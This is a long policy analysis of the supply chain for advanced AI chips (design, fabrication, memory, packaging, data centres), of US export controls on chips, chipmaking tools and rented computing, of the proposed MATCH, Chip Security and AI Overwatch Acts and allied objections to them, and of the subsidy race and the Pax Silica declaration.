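# Allied supply chains for advanced AI chips, US export controls and the subsidy race

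## How AI chips are made, and what the dispute over location is about

AI chips are processors for training and running large AI models. The best known are the American firm Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips, and of the machines that make them, mainly to keep them from China. It has also paid companies to build chip factories in the United States. It works with allies to keep the rest of the supply chain in countries it trusts, most recently through Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that has cooperated on AI supply chains since December 2025.

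These policies all concern where companies make chips and where the chips end up. Critics and some supporters fear that governments will outbid one another for the same factories and that production will go to whoever pays most. This fear is more justified for some steps of the supply chain than for others, because some could move within a year or two and others could hardly move at all.

### One chip, from design to data centre

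Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI computing, estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make (*NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*). Memory accounts for $2,900 of that and packaging for $1,100, while the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, accounts for less than 15%. Nvidia's gross margin on the chip is about 80%, which implies a price near $32,000. Most of the money therefore goes to the company that designs the chip, so a country that attracts a factory does not also get that profit.

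Nvidia is a "fabless" company, meaning that it designs and markets chips but pays a foundry to make them. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) puts fabless firms at roughly 90% of semiconductor companies and a third of the industry's revenue. By Epoch AI's count to the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's chips supply much of the rest. All these designers need software that turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout that a foundry can print. Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian, and Siemens EDA, owned by the German group Siemens, together hold over 85% of the market for this software, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). Chip design requires little fixed plant, so a firm could open a design office in another country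 within months, though it would still need the engineers and the software licences.

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits by photolithography. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer, other machines etch away or deposit material, and the cycle repeats for each layer. The newest process nodes (generations of chipmaking technology, named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations) need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML as the year's largest toolmaker, with revenue of $27.5 billion, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and the other three are American.

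Two Chinese toolmakers, Naura and AMEC, entered the top ten that year. The analyst Robert Castellano, in *ASML solidifies position as #1 semiconductor equipment company in 2025*, takes this partly as a sign that US sanctions have had limited effect. A revenue ranking is weak evidence for that, because it measures how much Chinese fabs buy at home and is a poor guide to whether the machines match ASML's. No subsidy could move the production of EUV machines soon, because there is no second supplier to attract. The supply of materials is nearly as concentrated. *After the CHIPS Act* (Kannan and Feldgoise, 2022) reports that Japanese firms held 90% of the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating.

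Most of the argument concerns wafer fabrication. Taiwan's TSMC took 75% of global foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives similar shares of 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% for the previous quarter. Both counts include older chips as well as advanced ones, so they understate the concentration that matters for AI. About 90% of the most advanced logic chips are made in Taiwan, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026).

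TSMC's rivals Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But these were laptop and phone processors, and Samsung still has to improve its yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) before it can win many advanced orders.

Moving fabrication is possible but slow. New capacity takes three to four years, and a cutting-edge fab cost more than $12 billion even in 2022, according to *Strengthening a Transnational Semiconductor Industry*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Another difficulty is that Taiwan has a steady supply of skilled workers and more than 300 chip companies close together, covering design, fabrication, packaging and testing. The United States had no capacity at 5 nanometres or below in 2022. By May 2026,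 one of TSMC's six planned Arizona fabs was running.

The finished logic die is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only three companies make HBM in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Samsung's share had been 15% a year earlier, so orders can shift quickly between suppliers, but factories cannot move as fast. The main new memory fabs will start production only in 2028, according to Counterpoint's research director, quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). China's CXMT has 9% of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM, according to the same report. HBM production is also spreading to new sites. Micron,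 for example, expects a new plant in Taiwan to ship by mid-2027 and a packaging site in Singapore to add to its HBM output from the first half of that year, according to 김 (2026) in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*.

Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one working unit. The dominant method is TSMC's CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), and TSMC essentially controls the capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Packaging has limited the supply of AI chips more than fabrication has, though policymakers long treated it as an afterthought. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phones and computers took most of the remaining dies. A foundry could in principle give some of those wafers to AI customers, but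 there was hardly any spare packaging capacity or memory. TSMC has since raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month, according to *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026). An American fab that sends its wafers to Taiwan for packaging remains exposed to a blockade of Taiwan.

Next, a contract manufacturer mounts the packaged chips on boards and builds the boards into servers, with ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta lead this work, but they do it in several countries, including Mexico and the United States. Assembly needs space, power, test equipment and labour, but nothing as scarce as an EUV machine, so companies can move it fairly quickly to be near customers or in response to tariffs.

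The last step is installation in a data centre, which can happen long after delivery. It is the easiest physical step to place abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, but an owner can put servers in any country that offers electricity, land and permits, provided the US government allows the chips to go there. Customers in other countries can then use the chips remotely, usually by renting them over a network.

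### What an export control does, and what a subsidy does

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how go abroad. The government can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls also cover some foreign-made goods that companies produce with American technology. Controls change who may buy goods but don't increase the world's capacity to make them. Buyers who expect a control can also stock up beforehand. The share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply that Epoch AI could not assign to the four big designers rose to about 38% in the last quarter of 2024. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of US controls, although the figure is a residual and may contain modelling error.

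A production subsidy lowers a company's cost of producing in a particular place. A grant is cash that the company keeps. A tax credit cuts the company's tax bill by a percentage of what it spends, so a 25% credit on a $12 billion fab is worth $3 billion, and the cost to the treasury grows with every fab that qualifies. The company has to repay a loan, so the subsidy is the difference between the government's terms and a bank's. An equity stake makes the government a part-owner that shares in later gains and losses. With local tax relief, a state, county or city gives up property or sales tax, often for many years, and the cost is easy to overlook because it is uncollected revenue. Goldberg and colleagues found government support for chips very hard to add up for this sort of reason, above all in China, where local governments provide much of it.

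### Why governments combine the two

If the United States alone stopped Applied Materials and Lam Research from selling etching machines to Chinese fabs, Japan could let Tokyo Electron, which also makes them, take the orders. China would then lose little, while the American toolmakers would lose revenue that helps pay for their research. HBM poses the same problem because two of its three makers are Korean. Controls fail wherever an ally sells a substitute, and allies often can unless one company has a monopoly, as with EUV. Even a control without gaps would not reduce US dependence on Taiwan.

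Subsidies can build capacity outside Taiwan, but unless a control forbids it, the subsidized fabs may sell to Chinese AI companies. CSIS argued in 2022 that efforts to rebuild a resilient chip industry would be "pointless" unless Europe, the United States and Japan restricted exports to China and Chinese acquisitions. It also conceded that restrictions could slow China for perhaps a decade but could not stop it. The best use of that time would be to build new capacity. "Pointless" is too strong, however, because a fab outside Taiwan would provide some insurance against war or earthquake there even if China could buy from it.

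The better evidence for combining subsidies with export controls is historical. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this explains why China has struggled to reach the frontier despite using policies much like those of South Korea and Taiwan, which had easier access to that technology as American allies. If they are right, subsidies achieve less without access to foreign technology, and restricting that access can hold back a country's chip industry even when its government spends heavily.

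### The subsidy-race argument

Against this stands the worry about bidding. Kannan and Feldgoise warned in 2022 of a race in which each country supports only its own industry, and economists fear what Goldberg and colleagues describe as a wasteful competition that fails to achieve its goals. Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Chip companies and data-centre operators choose sites largely by the size of the public offer.
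2. Several governments want the same projects, and each can raise its offer.
3. A government that stops bidding loses the project to one that continues.
4. Some of the bidders are outside the allied group.
5. So a policy of keeping production in trusted countries will either cost more and more for the same production or lose it to a bidder whom the allies do not trust.

The opening premise has some support. CSIS cites an OECD study in which 10 of 11 countries with major chip industries used subsidies, and CSIS attributes the fall in America's share of fabrication, to about 11%, partly to a lack of federal subsidies. But the Stimson Center links the same decline to the rise of the fabless model, and Taiwan's dense network of suppliers suggests that firms consider much more than subsidies. The premise about outside bidders is even weaker for the most advanced fabs. A government outside the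 group can pay for the building, but it cannot equip it with EUV machines unless the Netherlands licenses the export. Export controls therefore limit who can bid for these fabs. They limit bidding for data centres much less once the United States has approved the export of the chips.

CSIS expected any glut from overbuilding in the subsidy race to be temporary, because demand for chips would keep growing, and it considered national self-sufficiency a greater danger. So far, demand has supported the first judgement at the leading edge, where Counterpoint Research found that orders still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026.

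The conclusion also runs together four outcomes, and they do different kinds of harm.

If Japan outbids Texas for a memory plant, Texas loses jobs and tax revenue, and chips may cost more if the winning site is less efficient. The allies still have the plant, and their security suffers little as long as both countries apply the same controls. Taiwan is an exception because it could be blockaded. A blockade could do less damage if a fab went to Arizona instead, and more if a better offer drew the fab back to Taiwan. Many Taiwanese, however, regard their dominance in chips as a "silicon shield" that gives Washington a reason to defend them, and the Stimson Center reports that the American push to bring fabs home has reduced their trust in the United States.

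A fab may instead move outside the allied group, which harms security directly. The host government could sell the output to a rival or withhold it in a crisis. Goldberg and colleagues found that foreign investment is one of the main ways chip technology has spread, so the host could also learn from the plant. American and allied firms would then face a new competitor. The dependence on EUV makes this unlikely for the newest chips, but older process nodes, simpler packaging and server assembly have no such protection.

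Data centres may move abroad while the fabs stay where they are. The effect on security depends on the host country and on who uses the chips. If the host guards the chips and checks who rents them, the United States mainly loses construction work, tax revenue and some influence over the facility in an emergency. If the host lets chips be diverted elsewhere, or rents them to the Chinese developers that export controls were meant to stop, the move defeats the purpose of those controls, even if an American company owns every server.

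Competing subsidies can also make taxpayers pay more without changing where plants are built. A company that has already settled on Ohio can use a rival offer to obtain a larger grant, and the extra money goes to its shareholders. The government then spends more without improving security, at least at first. Kannan and Feldgoise point out that keeping leading-edge fabs in the United States will probably take further rounds of public money, and Congress may be slow to approve them if earlier rounds paid for plants that companies would have built anyway.

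## The legal texts on controls: chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes most American export controls on chips. Its rules cover chips, the machines that make them and, since November 2026, computing power that data centres rent to Chinese companies. Congress may soon add three laws. These texts establish who must apply for a licence, but some transactions do not require one. Whether Chinese companies end up with fewer chips also depends on enforcement, smuggling and what Chinese firms can make for themselves.

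### Which chips need a licence

The first broad controls, from October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it met both of two thresholds. The first was a calculating-speed score of 4,800, found by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second threshold was a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

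Nvidia responded by slowing the link. Its A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. The H800 was a similar variant of the newer H100. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and named the speed score total processing performance (TPP). It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A milder control covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters can sometimes ship these after notifying BIS and waiting for its answer.

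| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

The density measure discourages companies from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 would need a die larger than 625 square millimetres (2,000 ÷ 3.2) to escape both levels of control. Lithography machines cannot print dies much larger than 850 square millimetres, so the buyer would pay for a lot of silicon and get little performance. Nvidia designed the H20 for China within these limits, with a density of about 2.9, but BIS told the company in April 2025 that the chip needed a licence. The administration agreed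 to grant licences a few months later.

Licensing depends on the destination as well as the chip's score. Under the October 2023 policy, BIS presumes that it will refuse licences to export the most capable chips to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The same presumption applies to companies with headquarters there, even if they want the chips delivered elsewhere. Exports to a further group of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, also need licences, but BIS presumes that it will grant them. Exports to most allies don't need a licence. The headquarters test stops a Chinese company from taking delivery of H100s at a subsidiary in Malaysia, but it doesn't stop the company from renting H100s that a Malaysian firm owns.

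### How US law reaches a machine built in the Netherlands

Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and ASML's machines from the Netherlands, so a law that covered only goods shipped from the US would miss most of the trade. US regulations reach foreign-made goods in two ways. Under the older rule, a foreign product generally needs a US licence for export to China if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. The foreign direct product rule depends on how the product was made, and it can apply even when the American share of the value is tiny.

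An example with invented prices illustrates the difference. ASML assembles an immersion DUV scanner, which prints circuits through a thin layer of water, and sells it to an advanced fab in Shanghai for $60 million. Controlled American parts account for $9 million, or 15%, so the scanner stays below the content threshold. Four questions then arise under the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking machines, which BIS issued in December 2024.

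1. Is the machine on the list? Advanced immersion scanners are.
2. Does the machine derive from American technology or software, or does it contain a chip that does? A scanner contains many chips, and hardly any fab can make chips without tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. The answer is almost always yes.
3. Is the machine going to China or another embargoed destination? This one is.
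4. Does it come from an exempt country? BIS exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty others.

US jurisdiction ends at the fourth question, so ASML applies to the Dutch government for its licence. A toolmaker that shipped a similar machine from Singapore, which has no exemption, would have to apply to the US government. BIS created the Dutch and Japanese exemptions by regulation, so it could remove them without a new law.

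### The American rules on machines, and the Dutch and Japanese ones that followed

The October 2022 controls also covered tools for Chinese fabs that make advanced memory or logic chips at 16 nanometres or below. They barred Americans from helping those fabs without a licence, even if they used only foreign equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA therefore had to stop sales and withdraw their service engineers.

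Japan followed in July 2023 with licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands in September 2023 with controls on ASML's more advanced immersion DUV scanners. The Dutch government had never allowed an EUV machine to go to China. Neither country named China in its rules or copied the American ban on servicing. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls the lack of a servicing ban a major gap. ASML and Tokyo Electron can still maintain machines in Chinese fabs that are known to make advanced chips, including types of machine they can no longer sell there.

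In October 2023 BIS closed one difference with a conditional rule. It claimed authority over two older ASML scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if they were bound for advanced Chinese fabs and contained any American content. The claim lapsed if the exporting country controlled the same machine itself. The Dutch government added both models to its own control list in September 2024 and took over their licensing from BIS.

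BIS last made large changes to the machine controls in December 2024. Besides the rule explained above, it began controlling high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor, which affected the Korean suppliers most. Under a January 2025 rule for foundries, BIS presumes that a logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip unless the foundry's customer is approved or a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Without this presumption, a front company could order dies from TSMC and pass them to a Chinese designer that TSMC may not serve.

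### The AI Diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which extended chip licensing worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other embargoed countries were barred from nearly all purchases. Every other country had a cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) up to 2027. That equals roughly 50,000 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, though data-centre companies that met security conditions could exceed the cap.

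The terms for large cloud companies mattered most for offshoring. A company from a top-tier country could get a general authorisation to build data centres in middle-tier countries if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and put no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. This was the first control to limit how much of its computing a company could move abroad, rather than who could buy the chips.

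The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The withdrawal removed an obstacle to the large data-centre deals in the Gulf. It left in place the October 2023 licensing policy, which was looser for most destinations and did not limit the share of computing abroad.

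### The H200 licences

The administration next loosened controls on China directly, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. A BIS rule of January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 fits within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not, since the B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. The rule also limited a chip's Chinese sales to half of its American sales and required independent testing in the United States before shipment.

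Commerce had then approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) draws these figures from licensing records that a House committee chairman released on 19 November. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, however, and Nvidia has since said that it has halted H200 shipments to China.

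Smuggling can make the texts misleading in the other direction. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive American goods. The rules had allowed sales to companies like Megaspeed in Singapore, so reading them alone would not have revealed a problem.

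### Rented computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could legally train a model on rented chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The regulations covered exports of goods, software and know-how. A customer in Beijing who rents computing in Johor receives none of these, because the chip stays in Malaysia, its owner is Malaysian or American, and only data crosses the border.

Commerce issued an interim rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement applies to the chips, which the regulations already covered, so BIS did not have to argue that a rental is an export. Compliance falls to the exporter and the data-centre operator, who need to know who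 their customers are and which of them have a Chinese parent company.

The word "significant" leaves room for small rentals, and the rule has other exemptions, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+. Maggie Eastland, in an article carried by *Business Standard* in early December, calls the rule a first step towards keeping Chinese firms away from clusters large enough to train advanced models. An operator could still mistake a shell company for an ordinary foreign customer, and the Commerce Department would have to discover the mistake at a site outside the United States. But the rule gives companies a reason to vet customers more closely, since a mistake can now put their access to chips at risk.

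### Three bills in the defence package

An administration can easily change BIS rules, as the H200 decision showed. Members of both parties in Congress have therefore tried to put stricter controls into law by attaching them to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that has passed every year for more than half a century. They failed in 2025, when Nvidia and the White House helped to remove the Gain AI Act from the bill. The act would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips.

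The 2026 attempt has gone much further. Three chip bills were already in line for the Senate's version of the defence bill by July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks posted that month. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the negotiators needed to include them in the final version, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Those sources expected the final text within days and said that the bills had changed little. The negotiators had not released the text by 4 December, so the details below come from earlier versions and from press accounts of the revisions. Both chambers still have to pass the package, and the president has to sign it.

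The **AI Overwatch Act** would stop Nvidia and other chip companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, writing three days earlier about revised language then in circulation, call it permanent. The negotiators may have shortened it, or the two accounts may describe different drafts. The bill also covers remote access by Chinese firms, which would write at least part of the November rule into statute. As described, the ban begins one generation above the H200, which would stay under case-by-case review. The administration had already said it opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, so for now the ban would mostly prevent it from reversing that position.

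**Chip Security Act.** The act would make the Commerce Department require a mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad that tracks their location or monitors the exporter's inventory, to detect diversion to China. An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia weakened that objection on 30 November, when it said it would make its foreign "neocloud" customers, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, use software that can report the location of processors for US government audits. The tracking requirement would help against smuggling but do little about rentals, because a forbidden customer could still use the chips over a network even if their location were known.

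**MATCH Act.** The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act deals with chipmaking machines and has caused the most trouble with allies. It aims to make Dutch and Japanese controls as strict as American ones, by agreement if possible and otherwise by extending US law.

### What the MATCH Act would require of allies

The bill as introduced in April 2026 gave allied governments 150 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 36 votes to 8, lengthened that period. According to the newsletter Amuse on X, which supports President Trump and opposes the bill, the Senate's version is an amendment to the defence bill and keeps the 150 days. The dates in the table assume that the president signs the package on 20 December 2026.

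| | House committee version | Senate amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 240 days (17 August 2027) | 150 days (19 May 2027) |
| Single extension | up to 60 days | up to 90 days |
| Latest date | 16 October 2027 | 17 August 2027 |
| What triggers US action | No certification that every allied supplier has matched | Certification that an ally has not matched, that diplomacy has failed and that delay does material harm |

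Judging by the last row, the two versions seem to differ in substance, although ChinaTalk considers them substantively identical. The House version requires officials to act unless they can certify that the allies have complied. The Senate amendment, as Amuse on X describes it, requires action only after officials make three findings against an ally, so an administration could delay by declining to make them. This difference may matter more than the 90-day gap between the deadlines.

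The House text gives Commerce and the State Department 90 days to identify the Chinese plants that make advanced chips and the "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that no country of concern makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the world leader's. Talks with allies begin at once, and Congress receives a progress report after 120 days. By day 240, each allied supplier country should have two sets of controls. One covers chokepoint equipment going anywhere in China. The other covers nearly everything that could go to the listed plants, with a presumption that the government will refuse a license.

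If an ally has not done this, Commerce has to extend US controls to that country's exports. It could claim direct authority over the machines, remove the Netherlands' and Japan's current exemptions, or restrict the American components that go into the machines. The definitions make this legally easy because they cover foreign products with any American content, and products containing chips that presumably derive partly from American technology. In the earlier example, the fourth question would no longer apply and ASML would need Washington's permission. A company that shipped anyway would risk fines and, as ChinaTalk points out, losing access to American technology, including the light sources that ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in California.

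The bill would also change which Chinese buyers the controls cover. Present rules depend heavily on what each fab makes, so a company can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) lists five companies that the original bill covered wherever their plants are: Huawei, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The House committee version uses an existing statutory list, which ChinaTalk reads as covering SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. That version also covers every plant of any Chinese toolmaker, which would make it much harder for companies such as Naura and AMEC to get foreign parts for the machines they hope will replace imports.

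Foreign-owned fabs that already operate in China are exempt as long as their ownership does not change. Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an could keep importing machines under the existing rules, but a new Samsung plant in China would come under the countrywide controls. China would find it much harder to attract new foreign fabs, however large the subsidy, because companies could not count on getting the machines they need.

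The negotiators have softened the bill's rules on servicing. According to Eastland, earlier provisions would have stopped companies such as ASML from maintaining restricted machines that Chinese fabs already own. Now the companies would need US permission. How much this helps them depends on how Commerce treats the applications. The House committee version already included a licence requirement rather than a ban, and it defined servicing very broadly, to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance. Under that version, officials would also certify each year that governments review service licences "under the same standard", wording that comes directly after a clause on the presumption of denial. If the final text keeps that wording and officials read it strictly, a licence requirement could come close to a ban.

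Experts disagree about what a loss of servicing would do. Some cited by ChinaTalk expect the affected machines to stop within a year, while IO+ expects yields to degrade after 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would halt, because ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ Chinese engineers in China, whom the fabs could hire. Spare parts would be harder to replace than engineers. Lithography machines use up their lasers, which come mainly from Cymer and from Gigaphoton of Japan, although Beijing RSLaser might supply substitutes. ChinaTalk finds the bill vague on whether laser deliveries could continue, but the House version is fairly clear. It lists deep-ultraviolet light sources among the components for review, and if a country has not matched the US controls, it bars shipments of almost any item from that country to a listed plant.

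ChinaTalk also describes the controls as nearly permanent once Congress enacts them. A statute is more permanent than a BIS rule, but the House committee version expires after five years. It lets Commerce drop the American controls on an ally's exports once that ally has adopted equivalent ones, and requires Commerce to restore the controls within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its rules.

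### The allies' objection and the case for equal treatment

The Dutch government objects mainly because it regards export licensing as a national power, and it prefers to judge cases one by one. It told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. ASML also has a good deal of money at stake, since it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China.

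The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has taken the matter to the European Union. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, in *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed". Šefčovič added that European controls work and that nothing leaks through them. The claim about leaks may well be true, but it doesn't address the sponsors' complaint, because Dutch law generally allows ASML to service scanners at advanced Chinese fabs.

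Sjoerdsma's sharper argument, reported by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech*, is that the United States is inconsistent. It wants its allies to stop supplying the machines that make advanced chips while it licenses sales of the chips. The H200 approvals strengthen this argument, even if few or no chips were delivered under them. The AI Overwatch Act would weaken it only in part, because the act would not restrict the H200.

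The sponsors, led in the Senate by the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Andy Kim, reply that the present arrangement punishes American companies for their own government's strict rules. The Vandenberg Coalition, an advocacy group that supports the bill, complains in its *STATEMENT* that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service tools in China that their American competitors cannot. The complaint is fair about servicing, but it omits the controls that both countries have had since 2023. A congressional investigation found that five American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers nearly tripled their sales to Chinese state-owned enterprises between 2022 and 2024. Because the total includes American companies, it does not by itself show that allied companies took business the Americans had to give up.

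Equal treatment is also a weaker argument for the bill than it looks, because Washington could achieve it by relaxing its own rules. The sponsors' main argument is that China depends on foreign suppliers most for chipmaking machines, and that controls on those machines fail if one of the few suppliers stays out. The allies do not deny this dependence, but they disagree with the sponsors about how far the controls should go and whose officials should sign the licences.

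### Does the president need the law?

Amuse on X shares the sponsors' aims but argues that the president already has the powers he needs and that a fixed deadline would weaken his bargaining position. Existing law directs him to seek allied controls consistent with American ones "to the extent possible", so he can accept an imperfect deal. Suppose the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, offered to end servicing at the most worrying Chinese fabs immediately, in exchange for continued licensing of sales to some older ones. The president might reasonably prefer that to a wider restriction that took effect later. The MATCH Act would allow that deal only if it had the same practical effect as the US controls.

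The newsletter gives two precedents. In the first, during Trump's first term, Washington could not block the export of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer because the machine contained too little American content. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo appealed to the Dutch prime minister, the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. The second is the 2024 transfer of licensing for the two older scanners.

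The first case supports the argument, since diplomacy worked without any legal claim. The second counts against it, because BIS had already asserted control over the two scanners and had promised to step back if the exporting country controlled them itself. The MATCH Act offers the same bargain on a larger scale. The powers the newsletter cites have existed since at least December 2024, when BIS could have left the Netherlands and Japan off its list of exemptions. ChinaTalk found no substantive tightening of the machine controls between then and the bill's introduction. Congress proposed the law because the president had not used those powers.

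In October 2026 the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and the chip-equipment association SEMI warned Senate leaders that technical definitions in a statute go out of date. The House version partly addresses this by having officials review the equipment list every year, though they cannot cut it below a fixed minimum. The White House has reportedly asked for a narrower bill that exempts equipment for making older chips. That would please toolmakers, but some older scanners can print advanced circuits if a fab exposes each layer several times.

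Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If Congress passes it anyway, Sjoerdsma intends to discuss countermeasures with other EU governments and to ask the administration not to enforce the law. That request may have a better chance than the bill's mandatory language suggests. Under the House text, Commerce "shall" extend the controls, but the text also applies a section of existing export-control law that shields such decisions from ordinary court review. An American toolmaker would therefore find it very hard to sue to have the controls enforced against ASML. If the administration let the deadline pass, the pressure to act would have to come from Congress.

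## The agreements and subsidy laws that allies have signed

Congress is considering a law to make allies match American export controls, but the State Department has instead invited countries to join its Pax Silica group. The group's declaration has gained 26 signatories in less than a year, and some of them have signed a second one, on protecting AI supply chains. Neither declaration restricts trade or commits money. Subsidies come from national laws, most of which are older than Pax Silica. The United States also encourages chip companies to build there by promising them tariff relief.

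### The Pax Silica Declaration

The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the first declaration in December 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information describes it as non-binding in *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text in *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The declaration covers almost everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to fibre-optic cables and frontier models, but contains no sums of money, deadlines or procedure for settling disputes.

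The signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies. This wording lets each government keep its existing export controls. The Netherlands, for example, signed in June 2026 without having to change its rules on servicing ASML's scanners in China.

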